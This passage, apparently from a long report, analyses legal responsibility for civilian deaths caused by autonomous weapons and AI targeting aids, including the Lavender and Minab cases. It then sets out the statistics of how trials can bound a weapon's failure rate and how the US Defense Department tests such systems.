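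However, the state is responsible only if the strike broke a rule, which in this case depends mainly on whether the staff met the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, but they do not have to be right every time. If the staff had confirmed that the farmers had left, confined the search to a road that tanks were using, and launched at night, the farmer's death might be an accident that broke no rule. If they knew that it was harvest week and did not check the pictures from a surveillance drone overhead, the state would probably be in breach, whatever its spokesperson said. It would then owe reparation, although international law mostly leaves the claim to the farmer's own government.

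### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

To prove a war crime, a prosecutor must show a guilty state of mind as well as a breach. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have intentionally directed the attack at them. The commander in the valley directed the munition at tanks, so a charge under the statute would very probably fail.

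Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is a lower standard, and lawyers disagree about when it is enough. Heller notes that it sometimes suffices under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Under that standard, a prosecutor could ask whether the commander knew that the munition might hit farm vehicles and launched it anyway without good reason.

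The commander could plead an honest mistake of fact. A soldier who attacks an ambulance genuinely believing it is a tank lacks the required state of mind, and Heller adds that this holds even if the belief was grossly negligent. The defence is hard to apply to the harvester case because nobody held any belief about that vehicle. The commander believed only that the munition would attack tanks, and the trial report gave the rate of exceptions as two in 100.

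Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Nearly all scholars agree that a munition is not a subordinate, and an operator who lacked the required state of mind committed no crime. In that case, the rule would not cover even a commander who never read the trial report. A commander who ordered the launch would still be judged for that order, but under the stricter standards of intent, knowledge or perhaps recklessness.

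### How "unpredictable" can excuse or condemn

If nobody foresaw that the munition would attack this harvester, nobody intended or knew of the attack in advance. Heller accepts that no one is criminally responsible when a weapon does something no human would have thought possible. "Unpredictable" is therefore the most useful of the five descriptions for a defence lawyer.

A prosecutor can also use the word "unpredictable", because somebody chose to field a weapon whose behaviour was hard to foresee. Heller writes of the "predictable unpredictability" of autonomous weapons. He argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had acted unpredictably before, especially if its actions had violated the law of war. Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent when users can foresee that its unpredictability could be dangerous. Negligence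 may end an officer's career, but it is usually not enough to establish a war crime.

The defence lawyer is talking about one strike, while the prosecutor is talking about a kind of strike. A known error rate helps the prosecutor because it is written evidence of how often the army expected that kind of strike. If the error rate is 2%, each launch ends in one attack and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false attack in $n$ launches is $1 - 0.98^n$.

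| Launches | Expected attacks on something other than a tank | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |

A commander who orders one launch takes a small risk that it will hit the wrong target, but a headquarters that approves 200 launches can be almost certain that some will. The headquarters therefore comes much closer to knowing that such errors will occur in the ordinary course of events. In practice the errors would cluster, with perhaps none in winter and a dozen at harvest time.

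The headquarters can reasonably reply that gunners also know some of their shells will land wide, and no court treats them as war criminals for that alone. Some of the four false targets may be boulders or burnt-out wrecks. The 2% therefore falls well short of proving a crime, but it matters a great deal for precautions. Staff who know the figure have a reason to ask what the false detections were. If most were farm vehicles, keeping the munition out of farmland in August is an obvious and feasible precaution.

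The rate of false reports measured in testing can also be far too low for the place of use, because a larger share of reports is false where targets are rarer. If 2% of tank reports were false in trials where half the vehicles were tanks, 50% would be false in a valley with 49 other vehicles for every tank. A commander who relied on the 2% figure may have made an honest mistake, but a staff officer who passed it on without explaining where it came from is harder to excuse.

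### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists when a weapon does what would be a war crime if someone had intended it, but no one can be held criminally responsible. Campaigners often cite such gaps as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks campaigners exaggerate the problem.

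Some campaigners argue that so many people help to build and use an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller replies that a larger group also makes it more likely that someone knew of the danger. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it may not have known it could make this mistake, but if the programmer had seen it in testing, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. A court can also sometimes convict a commander without knowing the culprit's name. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

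Heller concedes that a gap remains when nobody foresaw the error, but says the same gap exists for human soldiers. A bombardier is not a criminal if an unexpected wind carries bombs into a village, and neither is a drone operator who honestly mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters. Heller's question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than people do. He expects that they will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers, because soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and misjudge what they see.

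Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that anyone can make this comparison between human and machine errors. States have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable, and statistics on human errors in targeting are lacking. She also thinks the distinction between human and machine errors is increasingly artificial. People label the training data and choose what counts as suspicious, and the software then influences which targets other people consider. When an officer wrongly approves a target, earlier faults in the system may have made the mistake inevitable, which one of her sources calls a "forced error".

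Bo's main disagreement with Heller is that she wants to close the existing responsibility gap, whereas he uses it as the baseline. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The officer who estimated casualties blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Bo asks whether armed forces use the word "mistake" too often for failures of the whole process. She expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who take foreseeable risks.

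Heller's account better describes what a prosecutor could prove today. He is also right that critics often compare machines with an ideal soldier. But his conclusion relies on a forecast of how well the weapons will perform, and he offers no measured error rates from combat to support it. The comparison with soldiers' mistakes also fails in the harvester case. No army has a trial report showing how often a particular lieutenant will mistake a harvester for a tank, but this army had one for the munition and could have acted on it.

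Such a report is more useful under Bo's approach, but that approach would need a limit on acceptable risk, which she does not provide. If a court could punish people for taking foreseeable risks, it would have to decide whether a 2% risk was too high and whether the same limit applied to artillery.

### Whether an unexplainable process can discriminate

The law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Bo asks, without answering, whether a weapon would become inherently indiscriminate at a 50% error rate or only at 70%. The munition's error rate would reach 50% in the valley with 49 other vehicles for every tank, but on the test range only one in 50 of its reports was wrong. Whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate therefore depends partly on where people use it, as does whether it is unpredictable.

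In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether the munition's process for identifying a tank can count as discriminating if nobody can explain it. He worries that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. A network might, for example, recognise tanks by the grass they stand on.

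Boothby does not give a firm answer, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. A decision to use nuclear weapons might need ten out of ten on his scale, while other uses of force would need a high or very high score. The text of the prohibition supports this approach, because it deals with directing attacks and limiting their effects, and does not mention explanations. Good test results could therefore be enough where the tests closely match the conditions of use. An explanation would be most valuable where the conditions differ from those tested, because the results are a poor guide there.

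He also considers the reply that people make errors too. He writes that others can identify, understand and learn from a human error, while an AI error may be so hard to explain that nobody can promptly learn from it or assign responsibility. This difference is real but smaller than he suggests. Engineers can retrain the munition on pictures of harvesters and test it again without knowing why it failed. The research on human bias that Heller cites is also a reason to distrust people's accounts of their own decisions.

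Boothby argues that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set out in the legal review and the instructions for use. If the instructions allowed the munition to be used over farmland, responsibility for the harvester shifts from the commander towards the state. If they restricted it to open desert, the commander cannot rely on that assumption.

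### Suits against manufacturers

The farmer's family might try to sue the manufacturer. In the United States, the main obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed. The defence protects a manufacturer from claims about a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government.

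In the harvester case, the known error rate would therefore help the maker. If the specification allowed 2% false detections and the maker reported them, the defence would look strong, although the report would weaken the army's claim that nobody could have foreseen the strike. The maker would be much worse off if its engineers had noticed that most of the false detections were harvesters and not reported it. The word "malfunction" also matters to the defence, because a munition with a faulty chip did not meet its specification.

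Even a real malfunction may not be enough for a legal claim to succeed if the weapon was used in combat. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relying on an exception for the military's combatant activities in wartime. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors. Although no court had found anyone responsible, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families 61.8 million dollars, without admitting liability.

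### Lavender

The best-known report of an army accepting an error rate in advance is about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to its sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved wide use of the list. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

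Bo quotes a passage in which an officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

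Under the army's description, a wrongful strike is mainly the fault of the analyst who failed to check, while under the officers' description it is also the fault of whoever accepted the 10% error rate and allowed such short checks. Outsiders cannot tell which description is right without the sample results and records of how long the checks took, which the army has not published. If the officers are right, the defence of honest mistake is weaker than in the harvester case, because an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and checks only that the person is a man, has done almost nothing to find out which names are wrong. The law of war also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt.

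### The Minab school

The US missile strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how people can describe a real attack in several competing ways. Most of the detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites more than two dozen current and former US officials. Reports that repeat it do not independently confirm it.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the main US database listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by around 2017 and a football field and play markings a year later. The analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database.

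Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to catch outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not do so before the strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but added that users can come to expect more of an AI system than its contract requires. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. "Malfunction", like "hallucination", therefore appears to be the wrong word for what happened at Minab, and calling it an "AI error" would obscure the database entry that mattered most.

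"Outdated data" is more accurate, but it too can make the strike sound like a clerical error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had reduced the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. These choices, which people made before the strike, bear directly on whether the attackers took all feasible precautions. Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, although not that it was ready in February.

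President Trump said in June that "Mistakes are made. War is nasty" (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). He also said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school (Hindustan Times, *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*). In September, however, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the missile had not gone astray.

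These statements conflict less than they seem to. If officers intended to hit a building that they wrongly believed was a barracks, nobody purposefully attacked a school. The legal dispute is about how they came to believe that. The investigators say that US forces acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), but lawyers dispute the recklessness standard. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

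The US military's findings might show who knew what. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been all but complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The report had apparently not come out by early December.

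### Whether labels matter if courts look at facts

A lawyer could object that courts decide on facts and legal definitions, so a spokesperson's choice of word makes no difference. A court would examine the orders, the trial report and the munition's recorded images. If the commander had read a memo about harvesters, calling the strike a "malfunction" would be no defence. A campaigner who called the strike a war crime would still have to prove intent or another sufficient state of mind.

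The objection is convincing for court trials, but these are rare. Bo notes that no prosecutor has yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Most incidents end with an internal inquiry or a press statement, where the first description can influence whether anyone asks for the test report. The facts may also be missing. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

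Critics of these systems can also obscure responsibility through their choice of words. Hehir, who wants clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, warns of a "partially hallucinated intelligence assessment" and of "algorithmic error" that spreads undetected. Both phrases leave out the analyst who did not check the assessment and the officer who allowed no time for checks.

Experiments outside the military suggest that wording can affect blame. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people different accounts of the same accident. Readers blamed the person involved more, and wanted her to pay more, when the account said she had caused the damage than when it said the damage had happened. The effect persisted when participants watched a video of a well-known televised incident. People might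 therefore blame a commander more after reading "the commander sent a munition that killed a farmer" than after reading "a munition malfunctioned", even if they have seen the footage.

Research on humanlike wording is less clear about who benefits. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided responsibility among those involved in making a picture. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), a driving-simulator study by Adam Waytz and colleagues, people whose self-driving car was in a crash caused by another driver blamed the car less if it had a name, a gender and a voice than if it was otherwise identical but lacked them. Humanlike language might therefore increase or reduce the blame placed on a machine, depending on the case. None of these experiments involved weapons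 or military investigators, who usually have more evidence than a volunteer reading a short account.

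## What a number of successful trials can prove

In the harvester case, the army's trial report put the munition's false-detection rate at 2%. Another army might finish its trials without a failure, but that would not prove its munition is safe. A munition that fails on average once in 500 launches will get through 50 trials without a failure about nine times in ten. Trials without failures only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and calculating that limit takes more than the number of trials.

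### The rule of three

Suppose that one trial is a run from launch to attack, and that the testers have agreed in advance to count an attack on anything other than a tank as a failure. If the munition fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 299 runs, this is just under 5%. A munition that bad or worse would therefore produce such a clean record less than one time in 20, and statisticians conventionally rule out those rates "with 95% confidence". Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit:

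$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication should still allow for a risk of up to 3%.

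If one run fails, the testers must add the chance of exactly one failure, $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, to the chance of none, and they need many more runs to reach the same limit.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The testers must choose a column before they start. If they plan 299 runs, see one failure and then extend the series to 473, the munition gets a second chance to pass. A munition with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass under this arrangement about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

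"95% confidence" describes how often the method misleads its users. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To calculate that chance, one must first say how likely the various failure rates were before the trials, which is the Bayesian approach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer it because it gives a direct probability for what happens next. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, in a particular mathematical sense, and watches a program run for a time $t_0$ without failure, they derive

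$$\Pr(\text{no failure during a further time } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The same formula also gives a good approximation for numbers of runs. After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is 50%, and the chance for the next 2,700 is 10%. A headquarters that plans 2,700 launches after those trials should expect at least one wrong attack.

### Runs that resemble each other

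Testers rarely have 3,000 separate sites, so 3,000 runs are more likely to be 100 runs at each of 30 sites, where the ground, vehicles and light hardly change between runs. A munition that handles the first run at a site correctly will probably handle the other 99 correctly too, so those 99 runs add less information than runs at 99 different sites would.

Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if two runs at one site are no more alike than two runs at different sites, and 1 if all runs at a site always give the same result. With $m$ runs per site, $n$ runs are worth roughly

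$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275. The upper limit is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

| How the testers spend 3,000 clean runs ($\rho$ = 0.1) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs at each of 30 sites | 275 | 1.1% |
| 10 runs at each of 300 sites | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 1 run at each of 3,000 sites | 3,000 | 0.1% |

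More runs at the same 30 sites are a poor use of money. Increasing the total tenfold, to 30,000, would lower the limit only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and a series without failures cannot confirm it, because every run at every site had the same result. Testers could estimate it from earlier trials in which some runs failed, or from the detector's scores, which vary even when every decision is right. Using more munitions does not help much with learned errors either, since they all carry the same weights.

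Trials of a decision-support system also resemble one another when the same person uses it. If 30 officers each review 100 proposed targets, an officer who approves one false target without looking will probably approve others. The arithmetic is the same as for the 30 sites.

### Conditions missing from the trials

The calculation so far assumes that the trials match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and say that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Distribution shift makes this a serious problem for learned systems. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties that black-box software and AI components cause.

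Without any evidence about the untested conditions, the only guaranteed limit comes from assuming that the munition fails in all of them. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this as a conservative estimate whenever an assumption behind a reliability figure may not hold. If a share $u$ of uses falls outside the tested conditions, and trials have shown a limit of $q$ inside them, the overall limit is

$$p_{\max} = (1-u)\,q + u.$$

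Suppose 2% of uses fall outside the tested conditions, where any use might fail, and the trials show that the failure rate within those conditions is at most 0.1%. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 2.1%. Ten times as many successful trials would lower it to 2.01%, and no number of trials under the same conditions could bring it below 2%.

The real failure rate is probably much lower than the guaranteed limit, because few munitions would fail in every unfamiliar scene. If this one failed in a tenth of them, the overall limit would be about 0.3%. But that tenth would be a guess, and so is the 2% of uses assumed to fall outside the tested conditions. The 2% is a forecast about a war that may not have started, and an enemy has good reason to create conditions that weren't tested. If new decoys put 20% of uses outside the tested conditions, the guaranteed limit rises to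 about 20%, even though the munition hasn't changed.

Commanders can reduce the share of untested uses by keeping the munition inside its operating envelope. This is fairly easy for altitude, season and type of terrain, which they know before launch, but they can do little about a paint scheme they have never seen.

A condition can also occur in too few trials to establish much about it. If 30 of 3,000 clean runs took place over farmland, the limit for farmland alone is 9.5%, even if the 30 runs were fully independent. A commander planning to attack tanks in a farming valley should use that figure unless there is good reason to think the other 2,970 runs, over desert for instance, are informative about farmland.

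### Retrained models

Trial results apply to the weights the munition carried at the time. If engineers retrain the model after a failure, the earlier successful runs become weaker evidence, because the new weights may contain an error that the old ones did not. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about faults that programmers repair by hand, considered the possible harm from a bad repair to be unbounded. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by it. Retraining makes it harder to argue that everything else still works as before, because it can change weights throughout the model, whereas a hand-written repair changes a known part of the program.

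Frequent retraining therefore leaves less time to test each model. If a drone unit retrains its model every week and can fly 40 trial runs in between, the lowest limit those runs can establish on the failure rate is 7.2%. Developers can supplement the trials by replaying old recordings through the new model, which costs little and shows whether old mistakes have returned. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes on those recordings, a pass is no longer independent evidence.

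Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains. Statisticians use "reliability growth models" to estimate a program's reliability from the times between its failures as programmers remove the faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command-and-control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. The estimate was 3.6 times as high by then, but the system had undergone almost 12 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so those that remain are mostly ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

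### False alarms where targets are rare

A low error rate per object does not mean that most alarms will be right, because the share of correct alarms falls as targets get rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the share for a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity drops from 28% to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{59} \approx 16\%.$$

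Testers can also work backwards from the share of alarms that users want to be correct to the number of trials needed. If 10 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers and the sensitivity stays at 95%, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.11% for nine alarms in ten to be correct. To establish that by the rule of three, testers would have to show the model about 2,800 vehicles that are not launchers without a false alarm. These would have to be different vehicles in different scenes, because results from 2,800 pictures of the same few lorries would be heavily correlated.

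### Software that must almost never fail

The best-known studies of these limits are about aircraft and cars. Civil aviation commonly requires that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes what it would take to test software to about this standard. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

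Butler and Finelli also examined several ways to shorten testing. Testers can save time if a system makes few decisions in normal use. For a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already processes ten or more inputs a second, so this approach would save little time, and the same is true for a detector that analyses live video. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

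Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail. If a designer adds a second recognition model to a drone as a check, the two models will probably also fail together more often than independence would predict, especially if both learned from the same pictures.

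In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did similar calculations for driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for reported injuries, and the same fleet could drive that in two months.

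If the cars are only 20% safer than people, showing the difference in deaths would take about 5 billion miles of driving, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes, and proposes a different method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the same formula as the rule of three.

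Few people would demand that a munition meet aviation's standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simpler and safer designs may leave their users more exposed to the enemy. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can collect about it.

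Testing can readily establish a failure rate below 1% if testers can find 299 realistic and truly different scenes. But stricter standards are relevant at the scale of modern targeting. US officials say that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. To expect fewer than one wrong target among that many, users would need a failure rate below 1 in 13,000 for the whole process, including the people who approve the targets. By the rule of three, establishing that rate takes about 39,000 independent trials without a failure.

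### Prior evidence

Armies usually know something about a munition before its first trial. They may have used an earlier model for years, or bought from a manufacturer with a good record. The Bayesian method can include this knowledge. In one convenient version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior evidence acts like $b$ extra runs without failure:

$$\Pr(\text{next } t \text{ runs clean}) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}.$$

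Counting the earlier model's record as 2,700 clean runs, on top of the 300 the new one has flown, raises the chance that the next 300 will be clean from 50% to 91%. Nine-tenths of the evidence then comes from a different munition, so the result depends on how similar the two are. For software, Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity. Even if a company's last ten products all met their targets, the next has only a 92% chance of doing so under their formula for an observer without other knowledge, which gives $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ successes. They think this is probably optimistic, because the formula treats all the products as alike.

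Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that starting from ignorance also causes problems, because the several standard ways to represent it give different results. After 299 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.17%. They think it better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information, partly because cautious limits can mislead people who use them in further calculations.

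*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related criticism of the rule of three, which is that combining several of its limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose testers run a munition's detector, tracker and steering software separately, 299 times each, without a failure. The upper limit on each part's failure rate is 1%, so adding the limits gives 3%. But if the three failure rates added up to more than about 1%, the chance of no failures in all 897 runs would be no more than about 5%. The correct limit for the sum is therefore about 1%. This limit does not cover failures that arise only when the three parts work together.

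### Simulation

A simulator can complete more runs overnight than a test range can in a decade. Thirty million runs without a failure would give an upper limit of one failure in 10 million runs, but only for the munition in the simulated world. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but added that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right.

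Testers can check a simulator by repeating some of its runs on a real range. A real failure must either appear in the simulation too or be a case where the two disagree, so

$$\Pr(\text{real failure}) \le \Pr(\text{simulated failure}) + \Pr(\text{disagreement}).$$

If 299 matched pairs of runs show no disagreement, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the disagreement rate. The upper limit on the real munition's failure rate then can't be lower than about 1%, however many simulator runs are added. If all 299 real runs were free of failures, they would have established that limit without the simulator.

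To claim that simulated results hold in the field, an army has to argue that the simulator reproduces everything that affects the model, which is a strong claim for smoke, dust or worn paint. Simulation is more useful for finding failures. If the weapon attacks a bus in simulation, testers can reproduce the scene on the range, even if the simulator is imperfect.

### Stress testing

Engineers test a bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will. If it holds, they can be confident it will bear lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the same reasoning works for software, which can fail on a particular combination of inputs without any recognisable overload. They regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find faults, not to estimate reliability.

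Detectors fall somewhere in between. Darkness acts like a load, and enough of it blinds a detector. But Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that smoke and dust can have very different effects even at the same contrast, so a detector that copes with heavy smoke may still fail in moderate dust.

Stress tests can still help estimate the overall failure rate if testers know how often each difficult condition occurs. Suppose 5% of missions take place at dusk, and the munition fails in 20 of 100 dusk trials. Dusk failures then add about one percentage point to the overall failure rate (0.05 × 0.20). A hundred ordinary trials would include about five at dusk, with a 33% chance that all five would succeed and the problem would go unnoticed. The estimate depends on the 5% figure being right and on testers having included every important condition.

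### Comparison with human error

An army may care less about an absolute failure rate than about whether the munition makes fewer mistakes than the crews it replaces. That comparison can justify a reliability requirement that is much easier to meet. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because surgeons are known to make many errors.

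A comparison may need more trials than an absolute limit, however. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

$$n = \lambda_1 \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human error rate, $\lambda_1$ is the machine's true rate, and the two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If crews attack the wrong vehicle in 2% of cases and the munition does so in 1%, about 620 trials are enough. If the munition's rate is 1.6%, the testers need about 6,200. They would need fewer if the army asked only that the munition be no more than slightly worse than the crews.

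The formula treats the human rate as known, but it was not known even for American drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, and the death rate per mile had fallen by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Bo noted that statistics on human error in targeting are lacking. An army could collect some by giving crews the same trial scenes as the munition, but crews on a range are rested and not under fire. Their errors in trials may therefore be a poor guide to their errors in combat, just as the munition's are.

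## How armed forces test these weapons and what the tests have found

To quote an error rate for a munition, an army needs people to collect test images, fly the munition on a range, have ordinary crews try it and check how it performs after delivery. The United States publishes its rules for this work in unusual detail but publishes far less about the results. Most of the trial failures that reporters have uncovered had little to do with learned recognition.

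The main US rulebook for learned systems is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 2024. It covers weapons and other military systems that contain AI, and concentrates on supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces most recognition models. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover a drone that learned its tactics by trial and error or a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. Test planners must still allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

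The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 advises on the earlier, developmental trials of autonomous systems. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as Maven. A companion guidebook from the same year covers AI-enabled systems more generally. Test teams may depart from the guidebooks, but they must follow the manual unless the Pentagon's director of operational testing approves an exception.

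### Tests of the data and the model

Testing starts with images rather than with a weapon. Under the manual, developers and testers keep four collections apart.

| Data set | What it is for | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model's weights | Yes |
| Validation | Adjusting settings such as the step size during training | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
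| Independent test | Judging how the model copes with images it has never met | No |

The independent set is the strongest safeguard of the four, because developers cannot tune a model to images they have not seen. It must not share any images with the other sets, and it should mix familiar scenes with unfamiliar ones. For the munition in the harvester case, the unfamiliar scenes might show farm vehicles, burnt-out wrecks and lorries under tarpaulins. However, testers have to think of such scenes in order to include them. The manual instructs testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and these may contain plenty of enemy armour and hardly any farm machinery.

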